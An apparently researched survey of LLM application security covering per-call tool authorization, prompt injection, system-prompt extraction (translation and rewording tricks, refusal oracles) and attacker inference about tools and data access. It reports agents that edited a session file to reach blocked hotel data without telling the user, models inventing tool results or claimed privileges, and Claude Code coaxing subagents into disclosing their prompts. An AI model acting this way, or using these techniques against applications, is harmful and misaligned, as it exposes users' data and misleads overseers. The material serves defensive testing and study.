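For a demonstration, the security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant with a tool that fetches a patient's history by patient number. Signed in as patient 1, the researchers asked for another patient's history and got it. The same request failed after they added a sentence to the system prompt limiting the model to the current patient. But when they uploaded a web page with a hidden instruction to fetch patient 2's records, the model complied. Finally, they changed the tool to compare the patient number with the login session, and the hidden instruction failed even with the original weak system prompt. The demonstration used one small model from 2024, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed, but the final result didn't depend on the model.

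### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether popular agent frameworks include this check. It distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools the model can call at all, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call may go ahead, given its arguments, the user and the session. "Capability" here means an available function, not Hardy's unforgeable reference. For example, capability gating gives the support assistant a refund tool, but per-call authorization determines whether the assistant may refund £400 to a given card today.

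Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three had capability gating by default, and none had per-call authorization. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool that the model named and run it with the model's arguments. They may check an argument's type, but that check would not reject an attacker's account number. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and supports keys with limited access. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplied. Stripe's servers may make further checks, which the audit did not cover.

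A developer can add the missing check to any of the frameworks, and Mellafe Zuvic calls the gap a matter for hardening and standards, not a vulnerability in the products. A general-purpose library can't determine who owns order 5521, but it could block a tool with side effects from running until the developer supplies a rule.

#### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

The gap between a tool's authority and its user's matters more if models often attempt unauthorized actions. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark in which injected text asks models to take a dangerous action. The benchmark counts attempts in a sandbox, so it doesn't measure how often theft succeeds. On average, 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

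That is about three times as often, but the paper gives no confidence interval for either average, and both groups include models with high rates. Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flagship, never did. The grouping also reflects price and suitability, and doesn't show which models companies use for this work.

A separate set of tests compared a crude injection with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task.

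| Model | Crude request | Presented as part of the task | Confidence interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 55.5 to 82.7 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% | 44.4 to 68.1 points |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 31.1 to 54.5 points |

Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, was less consistent. Its rate rose from 32% to 52% in English and fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish. The interval for the adjusted change in English includes zero. These tests used one author's attacks, delivered one way in a single turn. They still show that a low score against crude injections does not reliably predict how a model will handle a better-written one.

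#### The remedy

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tools and checks each call against a policy written by the operator. It denies any tool that the policy doesn't list. It then compares restricted arguments, such as a destination account, with a list of permitted values. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling. Some actions must also include an idempotency key, an identifier that stops the same request from taking effect twice. ScopeGate also denies the call if an error occurs at any stage. No part of the policy may come from a model, since an attacker who could influence the policy could authorize the call.

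In the main test, LangChain's default code executed a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account on a simulated payment system. ScopeGate denied the same call. It also denied all 48 calls in a suite of attempted bypasses, though an earlier version had accepted one that gave the amount as "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic. In a further run, another model received the reason for each denial and revised its attack over 40 rounds. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls that model produced.

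These zeros are not very surprising, because an account that isn't on the list can't pass a check against it. It is harder to know whether a real business could write a policy that also allows legitimate work. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but ten is too few to rule out a false-denial rate of one in five. Its lists must also stay fixed during a conversation. The shop would have to take the list of permitted order numbers from the customer's account when the chat starts, so any order placed during the chat would be missing.

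### When the user is entitled to more than the task needs

Some users have legitimate access to many customers' data, such as an accountant with fifty clients. Even a correct ownership check then lets the model choose among all of those customers' data. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Stochastic Deputy* with an agent for hotel managers. Each simulated manager was entitled to data from three hotels and was working on one. In the main scenario, the manager also asked for another hotel's figures for comparison.

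The researchers varied the reservations tool. One version had a hotel parameter and checked it against the manager's entitlement. Another had no such parameter and took the hotel from the session. The third was the same as the first, with an added instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. The whole experiment had 373 trials, and these are the results for the comparison request:

| Tool | Trials | Observed attempts to read another hotel's data | Reads through the tool |
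|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel parameter, checked | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel parameter | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Hotel parameter, checked, plus instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The check correctly allowed every attempt, since the manager was entitled to access all three hotels. By Gallo's definition, this is not a confused deputy when the manager makes the request. Baig and colleagues count these reads as leaks, but many companies would consider them intended behavior. The same wide access becomes dangerous when the request comes from someone else. In another scenario, the researchers hid an instruction in a guest's note. With the checked parameter, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 9 of 18 trials, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini and the three GPT-5.6 models never did.

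A model's response to one kind of request didn't predict its response to another. Claude Opus 5 retrieved the other hotel's data in all 18 trials of the polite comparison request, but in none of the 13 trials where the message posed as a system directive. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each obeyed that directive in all 18 trials. The GPT-5.6 models refused both requests. The added instruction worked in every trial, but the researchers tested it against the comparison request only with Claude and GPT-5.6.

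Removing the parameter stopped every read through the tool, but 12 agents, 11 of them running Gemini, got the data another way. The test kept the current hotel's name in an ordinary file, which these agents edited or replaced using command-line access. A tool has to get the identity it relies on from somewhere the agent can't write to. Baig and colleagues' real system puts this information in a signed token that an agent can't forge.

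### How agents use the privileges they have

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured what happens when nothing outside the model limits its tool calls. Their test system, GrantBox, connects agents to 10 real MCP servers with 122 tools for services such as cloud infrastructure, databases, email and files. A model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason attached. The researchers inserted five randomly chosen malicious requests into each ordinary one, one at a time, for a total of 500 attacks per model in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses each step after seeing the last result. In the other mode, it writes a full plan before it starts.

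| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.80%. Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because an agent with a plan can detect that a new request isn't part of it. Models were somewhat more careful with destructive actions and sometimes asked for confirmation, but attacks meant to destroy data still succeeded at least 72% of the time for every model, with or without planning.

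These rates are far above the 18.9% average for flagship models in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark. The two studies used different models, attacks and tools, so neither gives a general rate for agents. GrantBox also tested models without any added defenses, and newer models may do better. Its results show how much an application depends on its model's judgement when it gives the model powerful tools and has no other checks.

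### Real permissions and claimed ones

Models also describe access that they don't have. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) measured this separately from what models put in their tool calls. The study used six imaginary tools. Five had risky parameters that were left out of the description the model saw, such as a file tool's option to delete files. The sixth, a weather tool, had no risky options and served as a control. The researchers gave 16 models tasks that called for the hidden options, worded in four ways and under two system prompts, for 768 cases in all. One system prompt encouraged the model to try its best even if the tool seemed to lack the necessary option, and the other allowed only documented parameters.

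Models submitted a risky undocumented parameter in 0.78% of cases (six calls), but their text claimed or implied privileged access in 65.95% of cases. In one case, a model called a code-running tool with only its documented parameter and said the code would run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that contains it. A real server would have run the code inside the sandbox as usual.

The stricter system prompt lowered the rate of undocumented parameters from 0.93% to 0.60%, a difference of about one call, which is too small to show that the prompt helped. Claims of privileged access rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%, but both figures may be too high. A keyword search picked out suspicious responses for a second model to judge, and this process flagged all 128 responses for the code-running tool. Half of those came from runs that told the model to explain when it couldn't do a task,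 so the judge may have counted some refusals that only mentioned the sandbox as claims of privileged access.

The low rate for parameters doesn't make hidden options safe, either. The tests by Alam and colleagues included no attacker, and an attacker who already knew an option's name could ask the model to use it. If the server accepted it, the permission gap would be real. But the tools in this study had no working server behind them, so none of the 768 cases gave a model access to anything.

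An assistant's replies don't reliably show what its tools did. The shop's assistant may say it has opened order 5521 with administrator rights when it made no call and invented the details, and an unremarkable reply can contain a stranger's real address. The 12 agents that changed the hotel file didn't mention it to the user. Baig and colleagues therefore counted leaks from the tool server's log and ignored what the agents reported. A tester without access to the logs can open two customer accounts, place an order with one, and ask about it from the other. If the assistant returns the correct delivery address, which it could have learned only from the database, its tool has more access than the customer using it.

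Logs can also fail to identify who acted. Some agents in the hotel experiment used a session file from a different trial, and the server recorded their actions under that trial's name. In the shop, the database log would show the service account for every query, so the shop could not tell which customer had read order 5521 unless its own code had recorded who was signed in.

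## How much does an application reveal when asked about itself?

The easiest way to learn what an LLM application can do is to ask it. Many applications answer, though checking whether the answer is true takes more work. Many will also repeat their hidden instructions if the request takes the right form.

### Plain questions

In 2026 Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, asked plain questions of the AI assistants on more than 170 hosts. The hosts were all in the top 500,000 of Cisco's Umbrella ranking of internet domains, and dozens were in the top 100,000. All the assistants came from chatbot vendors, which Akamai expected to be more careful about security than companies that build their own. The testers asked each question on its own, without injecting instructions, asking for the system prompt, or building up trust over several turns.

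| Subject of the question | Counted as successes | What the successful replies contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Tasks, product areas, examples |
| What it may not do | 40% | Kinds of forbidden request |
| Whether it can search documents or a knowledge base | 54% | All said yes |
| Whether its platform connects to ticketing, support or documentation systems | 56% | 37% said yes |
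| Whether it can act through connected tools | 45% | 24% said yes |
| Whether it has access to private or confidential data | 73% | All said no |

For several of these questions, "success" means only that the assistant answered. Of the 45% of replies that answered the question about tools, 24% said the assistant had any, which is about 11% of all replies. About 21% of all replies claimed a connection to other systems. None of the 73% that answered the question about private data admitted to having any.

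Akamai may have used a different rule for the knowledge base figure, since none of the successful replies was a "no". Either every assistant that answered had a knowledge base, or Akamai counted only the ones that said yes. The company does not give a scoring rule or the number of replies behind each percentage. It also asked a smaller group of assistants to list their tools, and half of the replies contained a list or something like one.

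The 85% figure is the least surprising, because part of an assistant's job is to tell customers what it can do. If the online shop's assistant says it can look up orders, an attacker learns little that isn't on the shop's help page. Answers about boundaries are probably more useful to an attacker. If an assistant says that "internal systems" or "unauthorized actions" are off limits, the attacker gets some idea of which wording to avoid, and perhaps of which functions exist that the assistant isn't allowed to use.

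Akamai calls its results a lower bound, because a patient attacker with better questions would get more. That is a fair description of how much assistants will say, but not of how much of it is true. Akamai also has a commercial reason to treat ordinary questions as the start of an attack, since it sells a firewall meant to detect this kind of questioning and recommends it at the end of the post.

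### Asking for the hidden instructions

Attackers were studying applications through their answers well before most assistants had tools. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried existing injection techniques on ten commercial applications and got even partial results on only two. Some applications treated the user's text as data to analyse rather than a question to answer. Others enforced a strict format, or took so many steps that they timed out before showing anything. One decision-making assistant rephrased the user's text before analysing it, which was enough to disrupt the injected command.

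HouYi, an attack developed by Liu and colleagues, first used a language model to infer an application's purpose, and how its output depended on its input, from its ordinary answers. It then wrote an injection to fit and revised it after each response. HouYi worked on 31 of 36 commercial applications, and ten vendors confirmed the problem, including the maker of the note-taking app Notion. Success could mean stealing the prompt or getting the application to do unrelated work at the vendor's expense, so 31 is not a count of stolen prompts. In their pilot study, Liu and colleagues did not check whether the prompts that applications printed were real, because they were only testing whether the attack changed the output.

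The same question applies to a much larger study. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by adding instructions, files and connections to outside services. They took a random 5% of a catalogue of 349,000 and found 14,904 still available. A script asked each one for its hidden instructions and recorded the result as either a leak or no leak. Leak rates ranged from 88.54% for image-generation GPTs to 95.31% for programming ones.

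The paper gives the overall leak rate as 92.20% in its abstract and 92.90% in its body, both for 14,904 GPTs. The counts by category, however, add up to 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,650 GPTs. Most of the gap probably comes from two categories, "Other" and uncategorised, where the researchers looked at only 200 GPTs each, half of them the most popular. Four thousand leaks would still be a lot, but a larger doubt is whether the responses scored 1 were all real leaks. The method description includes no comparison with the creators' actual instructions, so plausible text that a GPT made up could have counted as a leak.

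### Planting a secret

A tester can remove this doubt by writing the hidden text. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) did this in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, an audit they call NEVAN. In October 2026 they tested all 363 distinct text models then listed on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They gave each model the same system prompt, which contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into disclosing the code. Only an exact match counted, and the software hid the code from the attacking agent so that the agent couldn't carry it from one conversation to the next.

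The agent got the code from 296 models and failed to get it from 50, a disclosure rate of 86%. This excludes 17 models that were unreachable or unable to hold a text conversation.

Counting four models released after the list closed, there were 300 captures, and 170 of them (57%) involved a change of language. Usually the agent asked for a translation of the instructions, and the code appeared in it unchanged because it has no translation. The system prompt had listed translation among the forbidden ways of revealing the code. French accounts for 119 of the 170, but this doesn't show that French is especially effective, because the agent tried it first and dropped each model once it had disclosed the code. It therefore tried other languages only on models where French had failed. Asking in English for a simpler wording of the instructions extracted the code from 67 of the models that remained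 after the first round.

The attacks succeeded quickly against the easy models and hardly ever against the rest. With the human steering the agent through the last group, about 2,700 more conversations produced one more capture. The 50 models that resisted include many of the newest frontier models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Newer models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5 resisted while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not.

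According to Serpa and colleagues, one capture proves that in at least one conversation the model put a user's request above an explicit system instruction. It doesn't prove that the model would do so every time, or that it would reveal a secret with an obvious meaning, such as a card number, which might trigger other safeguards. It also proves nothing about a different model, even one from the same developer. A failure to capture is weaker evidence, because it covers only the techniques that the agent tried. The experiment included no repeated trials, tools or retrieved documents, and it counted a partial or encoded leak as a refusal.

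The "eight in ten" of the title also depends on which models are in the catalogue. The catalogue includes four versions of GPT-4o and many small models tuned for role-play, each counting as much as a model with millions of users. The 86% figure greatly overstates the risk for a company choosing a current frontier model. For a company that runs an older or cheaper model, it is a good reason to keep passwords and keys out of the system prompt, as Serpa and colleagues recommend.

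#### A refusal that gives something away

During the campaign, the researchers noticed that refusals could also reveal information. They asked three models to repeat lists of random three-character strings. Some lists included the first three characters of the secret code, and others included the same characters with the capital letter in lower case. They sent each kind of list 20 times.

| Model | Refusals, random strings only | Refusals, with the fragment | Refusals, with the fragment in lower case |
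|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is an oracle in the sense defined earlier, because a model that balks only when a list contains part of the secret confirms that part. MiMo sometimes also explained that one item overlapped with information it had to protect. The code's instruction not to confirm or deny guesses may have caused this, since the models that followed it most literally treated a matching fragment differently from any other.

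MiMo was one of the 50 models that never revealed the code, so a model can keep the code from every direct request and still leak information about it through its refusals. Serpa and colleagues did not try to rebuild the whole code this way. Letters and digits form 238,328 three-character strings, so an attacker who knew none of the code would need thousands of lists to find a first match. The samples are also small. A split of ten refusals to none is very unlikely to be chance, but MiMo's 8 to 3 could be, so its sensitivity to capital letters is unproven.

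### When nobody has the original

An attacker facing a real product has no planted code to look for. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used agreement between answers as a substitute. Their attacker is a coding agent with 28 handwritten techniques, half of which take one message and half of which take several. For each target it picks the technique s with the highest value of:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ)

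Here r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is how often the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is a constant set to √2. The first term favors techniques that have worked. The second is larger for techniques the agent has rarely tried, which keeps the agent from settling on one too early. The agent had up to 20 attempts per target.

To score an attempt, Zheng and colleagues turned each extracted text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared two texts A and B by the angle between their embeddings:

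sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

The consistency score is the average of two text comparisons, one between repeated uses of the same technique and one between different techniques. Identical texts score 1 in each comparison. Zheng and colleagues counted a consistency score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction.

Comparing repeated extractions can help distinguish a real prompt from an invented one, because the real text should stay the same however one asks for it, while an invented one should vary. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) used a version of this check before *Just Ask* did, because models can write false prompts that look as plausible as real ones. The 2023 study trained a second model on 16,000 extractions for which the true prompt was known. The model estimated how much of the true prompt each extraction contained, given the other extractions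 of the same prompt. *Just Ask* uses a fixed threshold instead of a trained model.

#### What the agent recovered

All 41 models that the agent attacked through OpenRouter reached the 0.7 threshold, so the paper claims 100% success. That rate depends heavily on the threshold, falling to 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

The quality of the extractions varied even more. Only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, produced what looked like the literal text of a prompt. Another 29% gave detailed rules and priorities. The remaining 68% gave a name, a developer and general principles about being helpful and avoiding harm.

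Some of the extractions were certainly real. xAI had published Grok's system prompt, and the agent's version scored 0.89 against it. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code disclosed its instructions on a direct request, then helped persuade its subagents to disclose theirs after they had at first refused. The text for one subagent scored 0.94 against a copy that others had recovered from the product's software package. For two command-line products with public source code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the scores were 0.872 and 0.671.

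A substantial hidden prompt existed in all these cases, but there may not have been one for many of the 41 models. A program that calls a model through an interface like OpenRouter's normally supplies the system prompt itself, and only some providers add text of their own. A model with no hidden instructions can still answer a question about them by describing how its training taught it to behave.

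#### How agreement can mislead

Such a description would pass the test, because a model's habits are as stable as a stored text. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their score with two answers from an unnamed model. Both name the same developer, mention helpfulness, safety and honesty, and say that the model declines harmful or illegal requests. The pair scores 0.891, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a successful extraction with high confidence. But most commercial assistants would say much the same about themselves without a system prompt.

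Consistent answers can also be false. In the same experiment, 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one. All of them had passed the consistency test. *SAC3* (2023), which studied factual questions, argued more generally that a model can repeat the same wrong answer, so consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

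Zheng and colleagues also ran controlled tests in which they wrote the system prompts, and they report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt. This is weaker support than it would be with arbitrary prompts, because the prompts in the controlled test of defenses came from the earlier extractions and consisted largely of the same general principles. A model that ignored its prompt and gave its usual self-description would have scored well. A fairer test would give each model instructions it could not have guessed, like the code planted in NEVAN.

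The results on defenses have the same weakness. Asking four models not to share their configuration lowered the average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676, and a long description of the known extraction techniques lowered it to 0.587. It is hard to know how much protection these reductions represent without the score that an unrelated assistant's prompt would get. The records are also inconsistent. According to the caption to the full results, the researchers recorded self-consistency for only two models, yet the table gives a value for all 41.

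Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy. The safest reading is that their agent can recover real prompts, sometimes almost completely, but did so for well under 41 models.

### Why self-description is weak evidence

When a model answers a question about itself, it can draw on the system prompt and tool schemas in its input, on documents the application has retrieved, or on patterns from training. Only the system prompt and tool schemas describe the application as it is now, and the answer rarely shows which source the model used.

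Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on how Zheng and colleagues phrased the question. They suspect that its training data included other models' output. Ogundoyin and colleagues nevertheless relied on such answers to compare 21 custom GPTs that had resisted every attack with 114 that had resisted none. They asked each GPT which OpenAI model it ran on. All that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers concluded that the difference came from creators' precautions rather than the underlying model. But 11 of the 21 had declined to answer, and nothing confirmed the answers the others gave.

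An assistant's answers about itself can come from marketing text in the documents it retrieves. For example, the online shop's policy documents might include a page announcing that customers can change their delivery address in the chat, even though the developers never built the tool. If asked whether it can change an address, the assistant may find that page and say yes. Some of the answers Akamai collected about connections to other systems could have come from similar text, because Akamai asked what the vendor's platform supports, and a vendor's product pages tend to cover that.

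#### Tools that aren't there

Models also describe work by tools they don't have. For example, Alam and colleagues found that models often claimed privileged access without requesting it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test on a university financial-aid portal in which the researchers had removed the only tool that could read an application. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools and reported their conclusions as if they came from the missing one.

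Even a correct answer doesn't prove that a tool exists. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks after removing tools that the tasks required. The agents often continued anyway, and sometimes got the right result. In 91 of 100 correct results the researchers checked by hand, the agent had written a final answer without calling any required tool. One likely reason is that the tasks came from public datasets, so the models may have memorised the solutions.

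Much of this invention seems to come from gaps in the input. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents state values that a failed tool never returned, mostly when nothing in the input indicates the failure. Adding one sentence that names a failure state reduced these fabrications about tenfold. An outsider cannot know whether a product's developers have added that sentence.

#### Tools and data that are

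Denials are also unreliable. Every assistant that answered Akamai's question about private data said it had none, but the reviewers found that some could not have done the tasks they had described without such data. Akamai's explanation is that the models had information about the data but their safeguards hid it. A developer may also have instructed the assistant to deny having private data, or the assistant may have treated the question as a request for the data and refused by denying it had any.

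An honest model can also be wrong here, because its input often lacks the most important facts. The schema for the shop's order lookup doesn't show how much the service account can read. If a customer asks whether the assistant can see other people's orders, the model might reasonably but wrongly answer no, based on a rule in its system prompt.

### What would confirm a claim

The model's account of the application needs confirmation from other evidence. Which evidence counts depends on the claim and on whether the person checking owns the application or is testing it from outside.

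| Claim | What else could produce it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| These are my instructions | Invention, or habits from training | The owner's copy, or a random marker planted in the prompt |
| I have this tool | Marketing text, or invention | The list of tools sent with the model's input, or a result that only the tool could supply |
| I looked this up | A value made up after a failed call | A log of the call and its result |
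| I can't reach private data | An instruction to say so, or ignorance of the account's rights | The account's permissions and the checks in the tool's code |

An owner can settle most of these quickly. A random code like the one in NEVAN has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so it is very unlikely to appear in a reply by chance. Its appearance confirms only that the marker leaked. The text around it could still be paraphrased or partly invented, so the owner would have to compare it with the original.

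Logs can be used to check claims about tools. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) compares an agent's final statements with what the agent observed. If the browser timed out, for example, a claim that the agent verified the page is unsupported. The check works regardless of which tools the agent chose or how often it retried. An owner could check the assistant's answers to Akamai's questions in the same way, by comparing each answer with the real configuration. This would give the rates of false claims and false denials, which Akamai's figures don't include.

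An application's owner sometimes confirms that an extracted prompt is genuine. When a user extracted the rules of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, including its internal codename, Sydney, Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. Serpa and colleagues also recount a 2025 attack that copied the prompt of a popular mathematics GPT. The copy contained a hidden joke feature, which the developer confirmed was real. Even without confirmation, an odd detail like this is better evidence than a page of sensible principles, because a model is unlikely to make up the same odd detail twice.

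An outsider without the owner's help needs a result that the model could not have memorised, guessed or found in the conversation. The delivery address in the two-account test of the shop's order lookup is such a result. An order's current status is weaker evidence, because most orders are on their way or delivered, so a guess would often be right.

An assistant's claim that it can't access something is the hardest kind to check from outside, because it may refuse every request even though its account can read the whole database. A single successful lookup, however, proves that it can reach that record.

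## How do differences in behaviour reveal tools and data access?

What an assistant says about itself can be wrong, but its behavior still depends on which tools it has and what they can access. Testers and attackers can therefore learn about both by sending nearly identical requests and comparing the results.

### Paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the tester repeats a request with one factor changed and compares the results. The method comes from ordinary web testing. OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)*, part of a guide from a security non-profit, tells testers to check every function and request under every role they hold. Y-Security's *02 Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema* (2026), which reproduces a newer version of the guide, covers users with identical privileges. The tester creates two such accounts, keeps both signed in, and sends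 each request under one session and then the other.

Three factors are worth varying in an LLM application:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison can show | What else could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Wording, tool, record | Whether the application checks who is asking | Earlier chats or saved preferences |
| Message role | Wording, account | Whether the model obeys text more readily in one role | The text's position or formatting |
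| Tool | Account, record | Whether one tool skips a check that another makes | The tools may read different data |

Getting the same response after switching accounts is worrying, for example if two customers of the online shop both get the delivery address for order 5521.

Refusals are the easiest results to compare, but the model may word the same decision differently each time. Tool errors often reveal more. Suppose the shop's refund tool rejects a £500 refund on a stranger's order because the amount exceeds the order's price. The failed request still confirms that the order exists and cost less than £500. Timing can help too, because a request that reaches the database may take longer than one the model refuses by itself. However, response times also depend on the length of the reply and how busy the server is. The best evidence is a side effect, such as a new entry in the account's refund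 history, because the model can't produce one just by writing a reply.

This kind of testing is hard to automate. Scanners for other web flaws send requests and look for responses that indicate a flaw, but *A2CT*, a 2025 paper on finding access-control flaws automatically, points out that a scanner usually doesn't know what each user may access. Without that information, it can't tell whether an order it retrieves belongs to the logged-in customer or to someone else.

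#### A blocked request isn't always a denied one

Researchers have used the same method on guardrails, which are programs or models that review an agent's actions before the agent takes them. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios. Each had one operation and four versions of the evidence about whether the user had permission for it. A refund, for example, might come with an active delegation in one version and a revoked one in another. Two versions allowed the operation and two forbade it, so a guardrail that approved or blocked everything would get half wrong.

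The researchers kept 40 of the scenarios for testing, which gave 80 allowed and 80 forbidden cases. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to set out its findings and evidence in a fixed structure. None of the forbidden operations went through, but in 58 of the 80 cases this was only because the software couldn't read the model's answer. Only 10 of the allowed operations went through. When the researchers forced the model's output into a valid format, 71 of the allowed operations went through and still none of the forbidden ones, although up to six forbidden operations went through in later runs with more randomness.

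Someone who saw only the forbidden cases would have concluded that the guardrail distinguished permitted requests from forbidden ones. An attacker can make the same mistake by assuming that every blocked request indicates a rule or something worth protecting. To rule out a malfunction, the tester also needs to try a similar request that should succeed.

A guardrail may also check for something other than authorization. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, let through all 80 allowed operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund request is not harmful content, even when the user isn't authorized to make it. The larger Qwen3.5-27B judged all 160 cases correctly when it had the authorization policy in its prompt, so at least some current models can do this task.

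### "Not permitted" and "not found"

A lookup can fail because the user isn't allowed to see a record or because the record doesn't exist, and web servers have a different code for each case. According to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, code 403 means that the server understood the request but refused to process it. Code 404 means "not found". A customer who gets a 403 for order 5521 and a 404 for order 9999 learns that only the first exists. By repeating this across a range of order numbers, the customer could roughly count the shop's orders without opening any of them.

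The two codes together act as an oracle, a weakness that MITRE lists in its catalogue of software flaws, which is separate from ATLAS.

The technical standard for the web, as copied on the documentation site parlov, lets a server answer 404 to hide the existence of a forbidden resource. JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* explains that the company's platform for storing software packages reveals by default that a protected resource exists, because it asks anonymous visitors to sign in and returns a 403 to signed-in users without permission. An administrator can change the 403 to a 404.

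A 404 may mean that the record doesn't exist or that the server is configured to hide it. A 403 is usually stronger evidence that the record exists, but only if the server looks for it before checking permission. A server that rejects every order number outside the customer's own list, without looking any of them up, would return a 403 whether or not the order exists.

In an LLM application, the customer normally sees the model's wording, not the tool's response. If the order lookup returns "not permitted", the model's reply might be that the order couldn't be found. If the order doesn't exist, the reply might be an apology for being unable to share it. These mismatches make the replies a less reliable sign of whether a record exists, but they still reveal something unless the tool itself returns the same response in both cases.

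The distinction applies to tools as well as records. If the assistant says it can't refund more than £100, it probably has a refund tool with a limit. If it says only that it can't give refunds, it may have no refund tool, or it may have one but be following a rule against using it in this case.

### How much one reply is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a reply should change an attacker's estimate that a tool exists:

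odds after the reply = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a given reply if the tool exists, divided by the probability of getting it if the tool doesn't.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant has a refund tool, or odds of 0.10/0.90 = 1/9. The attacker then gets a reply that would appear 80% of the time if the tool existed and 10% if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 8.

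- After one such reply, the odds are 1/9 × 8 = 8/9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47%.
- After two, the odds are 1/9 × 8 × 8 = 64/9, which is a probability of 64/73, or 88%.

Now suppose the reply would appear 60% of the time with the tool and 50% without it. The ratio is 1.2. Two such replies raise the odds to 1/9 × 1.44 = 0.16, a probability of 14%, so the attacker has learned almost nothing. The attacker would need 23 such replies to reach 88%.

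A model's answers to direct questions about its tools and data access are probably fairly weak evidence, since models claim tools they lack and deny access they have. An error containing a detail that could only have come from the tool is much stronger evidence.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the replies are independent, given whether the tool exists. Replies to two rewordings of the same question often aren't. If the assistant took its first answer from an outdated help page, it will probably take its second from there too. In the extreme case, the second reply adds no information, and the attacker's estimate should stay at 47%. The attacker usually learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as a tool error, than from asking the same question again.

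An experiment in *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows how evidence builds up over repeated probes. The researchers tried to identify which of six models was running an agent, even though each substitute model was instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. They asked the agent to copy awkward strings into a tool's input, then recorded whether the tool rejected the input and how the agent tried to fix it. One probe identified the model 65.2% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 86.5% after five probes and 92.8% after ten, but only to 96.0% after fifty.

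Much of that information came from the retries. The first success or failure couldn't distinguish two sizes of the same model, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, but the order in which the models attempted repairs did so 93% of the time. However, Zhao and colleagues could see each tool input and error message, which a customer in a chat window usually can't, and they knew that the answer was one of six models.

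### What randomness costs an attacker

A model can refuse a request once and accept the identical request a minute later. A single pair of replies may therefore differ by chance, so the attacker has to compare refusal rates over repeated attempts.

Suppose an assistant refuses 30% of requests that mention a real internal tool and 10% of requests that mention an invented one (both numbers are again made up). A standard formula gives the number of trials needed in each condition:

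n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

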